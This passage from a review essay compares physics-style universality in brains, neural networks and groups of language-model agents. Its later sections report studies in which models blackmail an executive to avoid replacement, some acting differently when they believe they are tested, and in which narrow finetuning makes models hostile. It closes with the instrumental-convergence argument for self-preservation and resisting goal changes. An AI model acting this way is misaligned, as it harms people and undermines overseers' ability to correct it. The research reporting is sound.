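| Variance of cluster activity | 1.40 ± 0.06 | 1.37 ± 0.01 |
| Probability of silence | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Correlation time | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |

The model also approaches a distribution that is not Gaussian. Morrell and colleagues describe the agreement as within experimental error, but the values for silence and correlation time differ by more than the stated errors. For correlation time, the average over three recordings, 0.22, is closer to the model's value. The scaling requires at least five hidden inputs, and at least half of the neurons must respond to them. When both conditions are met, the scaling persists despite large changes in the other settings.

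Morrell and colleagues expect the same signatures in any system, including artificial ones, whose parts are rarely active and respond to several hidden, changing influences. Many units in a trained network respond to the same features of an image or text, so the network might show power laws like those in the mouse brain without sharing a fixed point with it.

Meshulam and Bialek reply that "hidden inputs" and "interactions" can be two descriptions of the same thing. We can rewrite a model of interacting neurons as one in which each neuron responds separately to fluctuating fields, and those fields may arise inside the network. They add that a small, fixed number of inputs typically leaves a gap among the eigenvalues, so the scaling can only be approximate. The model also does not explain why different animals should have the same exponents. The one input researchers can identify, the mouse's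 position, does not produce the scaling on its own.

The agreement between animals is the best of these replies, because Morrell and colleagues chose their model's settings to fit one recording. The mathematical equivalence supports neither side, since it means that recordings alone may not be enough to distinguish a critical network from a driven one. The data cover only about a hundredfold range of cluster sizes, which is too narrow to tell exact scaling from a good approximation. Meshulam and Bialek expect recordings of a million neurons soon, which would cover about a 100,000-fold range and might show the difference. Physicists would normally settle such a question by changing the temperature, but neuroscientists have no equivalent control in a living brain.

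### Why fitted models end up near a transition

Another common argument for criticality relies on physics models fitted to the recordings. The fitted models tend to lie close to a phase transition, and they get closer to it as researchers include more neurons. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (Carcamo and Lynn, 2026) shows that this can happen without any special tuning of the brain.

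They used 146 recordings of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 mouse neurons and a mean-field model with two parameters. One parameter, h, biases every neuron toward activity or silence, and the other, λ, sets how strongly all the neurons influence one another. The model has a transition at h = 0 when λ is above 1. They chose h and λ to match two measurements: the average activity m, on a scale from −1 (all silent) to 1 (all active), and the total strength of correlation χ. For large recordings, the fit gives approximately

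h = artanh(m/m₀)/(N m₀), where m₀ = √(m² + χ/N)

and N is the number of neurons. Suppose m is −0.9, so that 5 per cent of the cells are active on average, and χ is 10. With 1,000 neurons h is −0.0032, and with 10,000 it is −0.00045. The measured statistics are the same, but the fitted model is seven times closer to the transition because N is larger.

All 146 recordings fell near this transition, despite large differences in their statistics. Carcamo and Lynn note that earlier researchers had seen the same contraction in financial data. The correlations in the brain are real, since shuffling each neuron's activity removes the effect. But a brain and a trained network could both give nearly critical fits and have little else in common. The transition is also discontinuous, so it has no critical exponents that could define a shared universality class.

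### An exponent near 1 in visual cortex

The closest numerical match between a brain and a trained network comes from vision. Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice thousands of images and recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) recounts that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix fell with rank n as n^(−α), with α close to 1. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (2025) reports an exponent of 1.04 for the mouse and 1.013 for CLAMP, a network trained without labels on a large collection of photographs.

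This match has a good explanation that does not involve a critical point. Stringer and colleagues proved that, in a very large population, the eigenvalues must fall faster than n^(−(1+2/d)) for the response to vary smoothly with the image, where d is the number of dimensions in which the images vary. The limit on the exponent is 1.25 for eight dimensions and just above 1 for natural images, which vary in many more. A system that preserves as much detail as possible while still responding smoothly to natural images should therefore have an exponent slightly above 1, whether it is a brain or an artificial network. The likeness comes from a shared constraint, and it supports few conclusions beyond the spectrum itself.

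The match is also less exact than it appears from the two numbers. According to *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), a reanalysis of the mouse data found that a power law with a break in it fits better than a single one. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) found exponents close to 1 in the human visual system only in the areas where a power law fitted reasonably well. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) cites work showing that artificial networks trained to imitate the mouse's visual cortex can predict the activity of single neurons well and still get the population's spectrum wrong. Other researchers compare the internal representations of different networks directly, but the claim that these are similar is a separate empirical one, and similar representations need not share an exponent.

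### What very wide networks forget

Artificial networks have one well-understood form of universality, which follows from the central limit theorem. Each unit in a layer adds up the outputs of the N units in the layer before, multiplied by weights that engineers initially set at random. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ²/N, the sum approaches a Gaussian as N grows. Only the variance of the initial weights affects this limit, so weights drawn from a bell curve and weights set by coin tosses give the same result. With coin-toss weights and equal inputs, the rescaled fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian, is −2/N, or −0.002 for a layer 1,000 units wide.

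The choice of activation function, which converts each sum into the unit's output, still matters. Let q be the variance of the sums in one layer. The common function ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, which halves the mean square, so setting σ² = 2 keeps q the same at every layer, whatever its value. The function tanh flattens large sums. With σ² = 1 and no biases, a small q becomes about q − 2q² in the next layer, and after 100 layers it is about 0.005, almost regardless of its starting value. In their 2022 book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin used such differences to sort activation functions into universality classes, with ReLU and tanh in different classes.

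In this analysis, depth corresponds to scale. Greenspan and colleagues explain in their summary of the book that some choices of initial variance make all inputs look alike by the last layers, while others make nearly identical inputs diverge. Engineers aim for the boundary between the two, where information can pass through the whole network.

The theory extends to training if the network is much wider than it is deep. But in the theory's simplest form, the network behaves like linear regression on a fixed set of features and learns no new representations. The limit in which the details of the initial weights matter least is therefore a poor model of either a brain or a capable AI system.

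### Avalanches in untrained networks

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* makes the most direct claim that brains and artificial networks share their physics. The claim concerns avalanches, which in a brain are bursts of activity between two silences. In an artificial network, the researchers define an avalanche as a run of layers in which the signal stays stronger than it was at the input. Its duration is the number of layers, and its size is the total excess over the input strength.

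They passed random inputs through tanh networks 3,000 layers deep and collected about four million avalanches for each width. The frequencies of sizes and durations followed power laws, with exponents of 1.34 and 1.53 when extrapolated to infinite width. These agree with measurements of Barkhausen noise, the crackle of a magnet whose magnetization changes in small jumps, which gave 1.33 ± 0.05 and 1.50 ± 0.07. In theory, average size grows as a power of duration that can be calculated from the size and duration exponents. For the widest network, the predicted power was 1.59 and the fitted one was 1.53.

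The same analysis put ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, in a different class, mean-field directed percolation, which describes activity that spreads at random and can die out. Ghavasieh (2025) found in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* that changing the activation function alone can move a random network from one class to another. Artificial neural networks therefore don't all belong to one universality class. If these assignments are right, a brain could share a class with tanh networks or with ResNets, but not with both.

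All these networks were untrained. The researchers do not generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because a task introduces its own scales. They analyse no brain recordings in their main text, relying instead on earlier findings that neural avalanches follow the same kind of relation between exponents. Both Barkhausen noise and directed percolation satisfy that relation, so satisfying it does not identify a brain's universality class.

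### Loss curves that collapse

The most precise regularity in trained networks is in how their prediction error falls during training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained networks similar to language models, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, to predict the next move in chess games or the next element of an image. They tracked the loss, a measure of prediction error, and subtracted the part that they estimated no amount of training could remove. They then divided the remaining loss and the computation used so far by their values at the end of training. The rescaled curves for all sizes fell on top of one another. When the learning rate shrank toward zero during training, the rescaled curves of different sizes differed less than the original curves of identical networks trained with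 different random seeds. This held for up to the last half of training.

Their explanation starts from a common empirical formula for the loss of a network with p parameters after t units of training data:

L = L₀ + t^(−a) + p^(−b).

For a given amount of computation, the best balance of data and parameters satisfies a t^(−a) = b p^(−b). At a fraction x of the way through training, the rescaled loss is then

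(r x^(−a) + 1)/(r + 1), where r = b/a.

The number of parameters cancels out. If a and b are both 0.5, for example, every network's removable loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

The cancellation happens only if the amount of data grows with the size of the network, p, at the right rate. For the chess networks the best rate was p^1.02. When the exponent was raised to 1.2, the curves no longer collapsed onto one another, although the final losses were only slightly worse. In a separate experiment, using one learning rate for all widths also prevented the collapse. Each schedule for reducing the learning rate produced its own curve.

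In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the result to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. To make the curves collapse, they had to match the amount of data per parameter, the learning-rate schedule and the length of time over which the optimizer averages its updates. Meta's Llama 2 models did not meet these conditions, and their curves do not collapse. In one of the team's own runs, a numerical fault showed up as a departure from the common curve well before it was visible in the ordinary loss curve. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar collapse in six models that generate images.

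This is strong evidence of regularity within a family of networks, and it is already useful to engineers. But the networks on one curve share a design, a dataset and a training recipe, so comparing them is more like comparing Ising lattices of different sizes than comparing water with a magnet. The derivation also assumes the power laws and does not explain their exponents. Comparing the curve with learning in animals would require animal equivalents of parameters, training data and the best balance between them.

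### What a renormalization group for networks would need

Greenspan and colleagues want to use the renormalization group to bound the effects of fine detail, but they do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict physical sense. They expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence", and leave open whether a few relevant parameters could ever support conclusions about whole classes of AI behaviour.

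The method first needs a scale. In a network, this might be the length of a stretch of text, the amount of noise in an image or the size of an eigenvalue, and each might order the network's features differently. Researchers already use tools that split a network's activity into coarser or finer features. A coarse setting might give one feature for "scientist", and a finer setting might give separate features for Einstein and Turing. The network itself may or may not use the finer distinction.

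Coarse-graining also needs a notion of locality, to determine which parts to combine first. Two words can be close in a sentence, in meaning or in the pattern of activity they produce. If researchers choose a notion that does not fit how the network works, coarse-graining may create strong interactions between distant parts, and the simplified description will be no easier to use than the original.

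Finally, the method needs a direction in which to summarize the parts step by step. Greenspan and colleagues say that a single setting such as width or learning rate is not enough, because it selects a type of network and does not simplify a given one. The wide-network limit and the collapse of loss curves both compare networks of different sizes, so neither provides a direction within a trained network. Even with all three choices made, a feature might fade under coarse-graining and still affect behaviour, as U does in a five-dimensional magnet. It would be dangerous to leave such a feature out of a safety guarantee.

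### Whether brains and networks share a class

The five requirements for a shared class give different results for the two best candidates, avalanches and the spectrum of responses to images.

| Requirement | Avalanches | Responses to images |
|---|---|---|
| A named observable | Yes: exponents for size and duration | Yes: the exponent α |
| A common coarse-graining | No: bursts in time in the brain, runs of layers in the network | No: the same analysis of both, but no repeated coarse-graining |
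| A reason for convergence | Only for untrained networks | A smoothness condition that involves no fixed point |
| Matching relevant parameters | Not shown: the activation function can change the class | Not shown |
| A prediction beyond the first match | Weak: different classes satisfy the same relation | Mixed: some networks that predict single neurons miss the spectrum |

Neither comparison establishes a shared universality class. The spectrum comes closer to a real match between a brain and a trained network, but the smoothness condition explains it well enough without a shared class.

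A better test would be to apply the pairing procedure of Meshulam and colleagues to a trained network. The procedure needs only a record of many units over time, which researchers could obtain by showing the network a video. They could then compare all the exponents and the shape of the final distribution with those from the mouse. Unlike neuroscientists, they could also remove connections, change the inputs or retrain the network to find out whether shared inputs alone produce the scaling. If the exponents agreed to within 1 or 2 per cent, and still did after these changes, the case for a common universality class would be much stronger.

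Such a universality class would still describe only how activity fluctuates in large groups of units. A mouse and a macaque may both belong to it while behaving very differently.

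## Experiments on language-model agents, in groups and singly

Testing claims about how AI systems behave requires experiments on their behaviour. Some physicists run such experiments by grouping many copies of a language model and measuring how the group reaches agreement.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each group consisted of N copies of one model, called agents, and each agent supported one of two meaningless opinions, labelled k and z. At each step a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' opinions under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

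The average opinion m is the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by N. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when it is unanimous. In nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion approximately followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very large β it almost always joins the majority. After the team rescaled m by each model's β, the nine curves fell onto a single curve. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

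### Why agreement needs β above 1

Suppose 60 per cent of a group supports the first opinion, so m = 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent has a 69 per cent chance of choosing that opinion, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 55 per cent, and the majority tends to shrink.

In general, if one unit of time gives each agent one turn on average, m changes at the average rate

dm/dt = 2P(m) − 1 − m = tanh(βm) − m.

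When m is small, tanh(βm) is nearly βm, so the rate is about (β − 1)m. A small chance majority therefore grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1. Growth stops when m = tanh(βm). At β = 1.1 it stops with about 75 per cent of the agents on one side, and at β = 2 with about 98 per cent.

The mean-field model of a magnet obeys the same equation, with m as the magnetization and β as the inverse temperature. Just above β = 1, the solution is m ≈ √(3(β − 1)), so the order parameter has the mean-field exponent 1/2.

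The common curve is weaker evidence of a shared law than it looks. The team fitted a separate β to each model before comparing the curves, and the formula is the logistic curve written another way, which statisticians routinely fit to choices between two options. The exponent of 1/2 is also expected, because every agent responds equally to all the others.

The curve also passed only part of Batterman's test of stability under perturbation. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, made no substantial difference, but rewording the prompt sometimes did. Two of five prompt wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the formula fits poorly, and one had a similar but milder effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

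### The critical group size and the comparison with people

De Marzo and colleagues counted a group as coordinated only if it became unanimous, which takes more than a stable majority. When β is large, an agent chooses the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a settled group contains about N e^(−2β) dissenters. If there is only about one, chance soon removes it. This requires

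β > ½ ln N.

The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. With β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter and soon becomes unanimous. A group of 1,000 has about 21 dissenters and becomes unanimous only if they all change sides before anyone else defects. The expected time until that happens grows exponentially with N.

In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew. The critical group size is where the falling β meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In one run, 150 copies of Llama 3 70B failed to agree. The experimenters repeatedly split the group by opinion and started again, which left smaller groups that did not split further, including one of 25.

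The claim that some models coordinate "beyond human scale" rests on Dunbar's number. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar related brain structure to group size in primates, and his work suggests a limit of about 200 for informal human groups. De Marzo and colleagues plotted the models' critical group sizes against their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Critical group size rose roughly exponentially with score, and the human point lay close to the fitted line.

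Dunbar's number measures how many personal relationships someone can maintain, whereas the critical group size measures how many copies of a model can agree unanimously on one of two meaningless letters when each copy can see every vote. A thousand agents with β = 2 do not meet that standard, even though 98 per cent of them agree. No people took part in the experiment, and nobody has shown that 200 people would reach unanimity under the same conditions.

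### Whether the limit is one of perception

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models and asked why a critical size should exist. The equation m = tanh(βm) does not contain the group size N. A magnet's temperature doesn't depend on how many atoms it has, and in the mean-field model a finite size only blurs the transition. If a lasting majority becomes impossible in large groups, β itself must fall below 1 in those groups.

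Itkin found that the models identified a 75 to 25 per cent majority at every group size, but some missed narrow majorities in long lists. β fell with group size in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. It stayed near 1.9 in a DeepSeek model, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities without error. When Itkin added the tally of opinions to GPT-4o's prompt, β no longer fell as groups grew. Itkin concludes that the critical size is a perceptual limit on turning a list into a count, not a thermodynamic threshold.

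The second half of that conclusion is sound. No correlation length diverges as the group reaches its critical size, so this is not a critical point like water's. The evidence for a limit of perception is mixed. De Marzo and colleagues had also asked their models to name the most frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly followed majorities, was right 80 per cent of the time on nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters. One of Itkin's controls gave a similar result. GPT-4o showed no decline with group size when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common. These models can apparently find the majority in a long list, but some don't reliably follow it when the prompt asks which opinion they want to support.

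The two sets of critical sizes are also not comparable, because Itkin places the threshold at β = 1 and De Marzo and colleagues place it at β = ½ ln N. With a constant β of 1.9, the DeepSeek model has an infinite critical size by Itkin's definition and a critical size of about 45 by De Marzo and colleagues' definition.

### Biased groups and tipping points

The 2025 experiment swapped the labels k and z at random to cancel any preference between them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, left such preferences in place. They tested nine newer models on 100 pairs of opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "globalism" and "nationalism". Almost all the responses fitted

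P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where h measures the model's bias toward the first opinion.

The bias acts like a magnetic field, which is a relevant parameter, so these groups have a critical point only when h is zero. With a bias, a group can stay stuck in a majority that goes against its own preference. This requires β to be above 1 and the size of h to be below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

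At β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within it for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

For example, evenly split groups of Gemma agents moved toward "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". If 90 per cent of the agents supported "biological sex classification" at the start, the group nearly always stayed with it. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents moved to "gender self-identification" from every starting point. In a group of 50 Gemma agents, the experimenters also added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. The group kept the opinion that the added agents had imposed. The theory predicted such tipping points well from β and h.

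In three of these models, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, so the decline in the older models is not a general property of language-model groups.

### Naming conventions

Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. The prompt described an agent's last five encounters and did not mention a wider group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on one letter with all four models tested, and with three of them did so within about 15 rounds.

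The winning letters differed between models, and testing agents alone did not reliably predict them. When the only choices were Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8 per cent of first encounters, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter the figure was 56.3 per cent. The model responded differently to equivalent histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next with a probability of 0.85. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q with a probability of only 0.45. Repeated encounters amplified this asymmetry until the whole group favoured M.

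Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 per cent in one case with Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent in one case with Llama 2 70B.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to eleven pairs of words and four models. They recorded each model's choice probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters, which let them simulate much larger groups without querying the model at every step.

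The outcome depended on the words, the model and the size of the group. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

In large enough groups, random variation averages out, and every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. Two agents were enough for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", but it took about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". An evaluator who tested one agent, or even a group of 24, could therefore be misled about a larger deployment.

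### Predicting cascades on networks

In most real networks an agent sees only its own contacts. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 copies of one small open-weight model, mistral:7b, on several social networks. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too.

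Whether an agent shared a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 out of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. The curves for different numbers of contacts therefore do not fall onto one another. Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, an agent shared the one about gun rights 82 per cent of the time, but each of the other three at most 23 per cent.

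Baumann and Starnini could still predict the cascades by measuring the response separately for each number of contacts in their networks and putting the results into a mean-field theory. Its predictions closely matched the full simulations, but they failed when the response was averaged over the number of contacts. For a network with a few highly connected hubs, the averaged response implied that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade, whereas the separate measurements implied that it would take about 4 to 13 per cent of all agents.

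This prediction worked because the experimenters had measured everything the agents responded to. That is almost the opposite of universality, which allows a prediction when most of the details are unknown. Changing the model can also matter as much as changing the network. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) reports that opinions in Llama groups shifted with the pattern of contacts, while those in Gemma groups hardly changed.

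### Detailed balance

The broadest claim of a law that holds across models concerns the sequence of outputs that a model generates when each output becomes its next input. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, report that these sequences tend toward detailed balance, a property of physical systems in equilibrium. Let P(g|f) be the probability of moving from state f to state g, and π(f) the long-run share of time spent in f. Detailed balance means that

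π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g)

for every pair of states, so moves in each direction are equally common in the long run.

Detailed balance rules out circulation. Suppose a system moves among states A, B and C, going from A to B, B to C or C to A with probability 0.6, and the other way round with probability 0.4. It spends a third of its time in each state, but it violates detailed balance because it tends to go round in one direction. The three forward probabilities multiply to 0.216 and the three backward ones to 0.064. Under detailed balance the two products would be equal for every loop. Each state f would then have a potential V(f), like a height on a landscape, with

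ln[P(g|f)/P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

In the first task, the model was given a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 through Z as 26, such as ATTITUDE, and had to produce another. In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 and GPT-5 Nano 645, so only GPT-5 Nano gave enough variety for a direct test with loops. The forward and backward products agreed within the errors for 140 sets of three words.

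Song and colleagues ran a larger test on an agent that uses several language models to propose formulas to fit a set of data. They recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. They later added tasks with Qwen2.5-72B and controls in which the states were random strings. The table gives the correlation r between the two sides of the potential equation. If detailed balance held exactly and the data were perfect, r would be 1.

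| Task | Model | States | Pairs compared | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | Several | 7,484 | 1,317 | 0.92 |
| Words adding up to 100 | GPT-5 Nano | 645 | 329 | 0.77 |
| Five-letter words beginning with S | Qwen2.5-72B | 206 | 240 | 0.58 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | Qwen2.5-72B | 41 | 15 | 0.79 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10 | Qwen2.5-72B | 69 | 7 | 0.84 |
| Random strings (control) | GPT-5 Nano | 64 | 455 | 0.37 |
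| Random strings (control) | Qwen2.5, five sizes | 66 | 172 | 0.43 |

The meaningful tasks all score higher than the controls, so the tendency seems real, but it is clearly imperfect. For the words beginning with S, the measured score is 0.58, while a system with exact detailed balance would give about 0.88 with the same amount of data. The fitting procedure also produces some correlation by itself, about 0.52 in the task with only seven pairs.

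These results are not enough to establish a law that is independent of the model. The most impressive one comes from an agent that mixes several models, so it doesn't show that each model obeys the law separately. Part of the effect also has an ordinary explanation. A model that ignored its input and drew every word from the same distribution would satisfy detailed balance exactly, because P(g|f) would equal π(g). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this, since most other words almost always led it to ATTITUDE.

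Even if language models satisfied detailed balance perfectly, that would not put them in one universality class. Water, iron and superfluid helium all satisfy detailed balance in equilibrium, yet they belong to three different classes. Song and colleagues present the law as a conjecture and treat the potential as specific to each task. A stronger test would check whether two unrelated models assign the same potentials to the same set of states.

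### Whether a single model's conduct survives changes in detail

The group experiments mostly involve harmless choices. The best-known comparison of harmful conduct across developers is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair.

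Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models misread the original scenario, so the team adapted it for them. The blackmail rate in the adapted versions was 12 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 9 per cent for o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini.

The same kind of harmful act thus appeared in models from competing companies, and this is evidence of robustness across language models. The rates are far less stable. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. Training can also remove the behaviour from this test. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward never blackmail anyone in it. This result shows that a high rate is not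 a fixed property of language models, though it does not show how those models would act in a situation unlike the test.

Small changes in training can also make a model behave much worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples requested the same insecure code for a computer security class, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than its content.

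Several models show this sensitivity. In the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice and other narrow datasets. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it. A narrow dataset can change how a model behaves in many other areas, much as a slight bias toward one axis changes the large-scale behaviour of a magnet. This is only an analogy, because nobody has derived the effect from a coarse-graining procedure.

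A third experiment found an effect that depends on whether two models were built on the same underlying model, a detail no user could see. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a "student" model on them. When the student was GPT-4.1 nano, the model the teacher was built on, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

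The trait generally did not pass between models with different starting points. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has taken one small training step, then a small enough step by the student toward the teacher's outputs cannot make the student worse on the teacher's own training objective. The theorem applies to any inputs, but not to models with different starting weights. Schrodi and colleagues later found, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), that the transfer is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppresses it.

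Two models can therefore look alike in ordinary use and still respond differently to the same training data, because they started from different weights. An assessor needs to take those starting weights into account when judging how such data affects a model.

### What repeats across models

The general form of a behaviour often repeats from one model to another, while the numbers and the direction vary.

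| Experiment | What repeats | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Following a majority | An S-shaped response in most models | β, the bias, and how β changes with group size |
| Agreeing on a name | Agreement in most groups, with a more predictable outcome in larger ones | The winning word and the minority needed to overturn it |
| Generating states in sequence | A tendency toward detailed balance | The strength of the tendency and the range of states |
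| Threat of replacement | Blackmail by models from several developers | The rate, from zero to 96 per cent |
| Training on narrow harmful data | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects | How often they occur |
| Training on another model's numbers | Transfer of traits between models with the same starting point | Whether two given models share one |

Systems with different β can still belong to the same universality class, just as xenon and neon do despite their very different critical temperatures. The evidence still lacks matching exponents from groups in which the pattern of contacts matters. Agents on a two-dimensional lattice would be a better test than groups in which everyone sees everyone, because the Ising class has an exponent of 1/8 on the lattice and 1/2 when everyone sees everyone. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites an experiment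 of this kind. Rewording the prompts changed the measured parameters but left the collective behaviour qualitatively similar, which is encouraging but does not show that the exponents match.

The models also have more in common than a fluid and a magnet do. Most of them learned from overlapping collections of human text and were then trained further in similar ways. Copying from that text could therefore explain many of the similarities, including the tendency to follow a majority.

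### People and animals under the same protocol

Many studies compare new results from models with old results from humans. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people went along with a unanimous wrong answer in about 32 per cent of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as a benchmark for models that see seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models read these answers in a list, however, whereas Asch's participants sat in a room with other people. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested conformed, strongly when the suggested answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far from it. It also found that ten peers often had no more influence than five.

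The naming game allows a closer comparison with people, because Ashery and colleagues based their design on earlier laboratory experiments with human groups. Those groups also settled on shared names without central direction, and a committed minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention. Among the models, the minority needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, which includes the human figure but is too wide a range to count as agreement with it. For sharing on networks, Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that the fraction of contacts needed to persuade Skype users does not depend on how many contacts they have. Among their language-model agents, that fraction fell as the number of contacts rose.

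A few studies give people and models the same task. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests more than 20 models on questions from a 2010 experiment in which about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham tried to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts 12 open-ended questions to both people and models. Its preregistered hypothesis is that models will do better when the aim is to give the same answer, and people will do better when the aim is to give different ones.

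*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), the most direct comparison of group dynamics, found a clear difference between people and language models in a game where the players share a goal but can't see everything the others do. People adapted and then settled into steady behaviour, while the models often failed to improve from one game to the next and changed their actions too often for the group to converge. Telling the players how large their error was helped people substantially but made little difference to the models.

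None of these studies tested animals or measured β in people, but both seem possible. Experimenters could show people the same shuffled lists of opinions and fit the same curve. They could also let fish or ants choose between two routes after seeing how many others took each one, and the same formula would apply to those choices.

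## Arguments that AI systems and living agents share risks whatever they are made of

The best-known argument for treating AI systems and living agents alike starts from the idea that every capable system with a goal faces the same practical constraints. The argument does not require testing whether these systems and agents behave alike, although fish, people and language models could all take the same test to find out.

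1. Some animals and some AI systems are goal-directed, which means that they choose actions according to how well the actions serve a goal.
2. Certain means, such as continuing to operate and controlling resources, help with almost any goal.
3. A capable goal-directed system will therefore tend to pursue those means.
4. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 depends on what the system is made of.
5. Pursuing those means leads to conflict with anyone who needs the same resources or wants to switch the system off, so animals and AI systems share this source of risk.

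Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could do harm, because almost any goal would lead them to protect and improve themselves, acquire resources and stop others from changing their goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this claim instrumental convergence, and his list of means also includes better technology. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to protect itself because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

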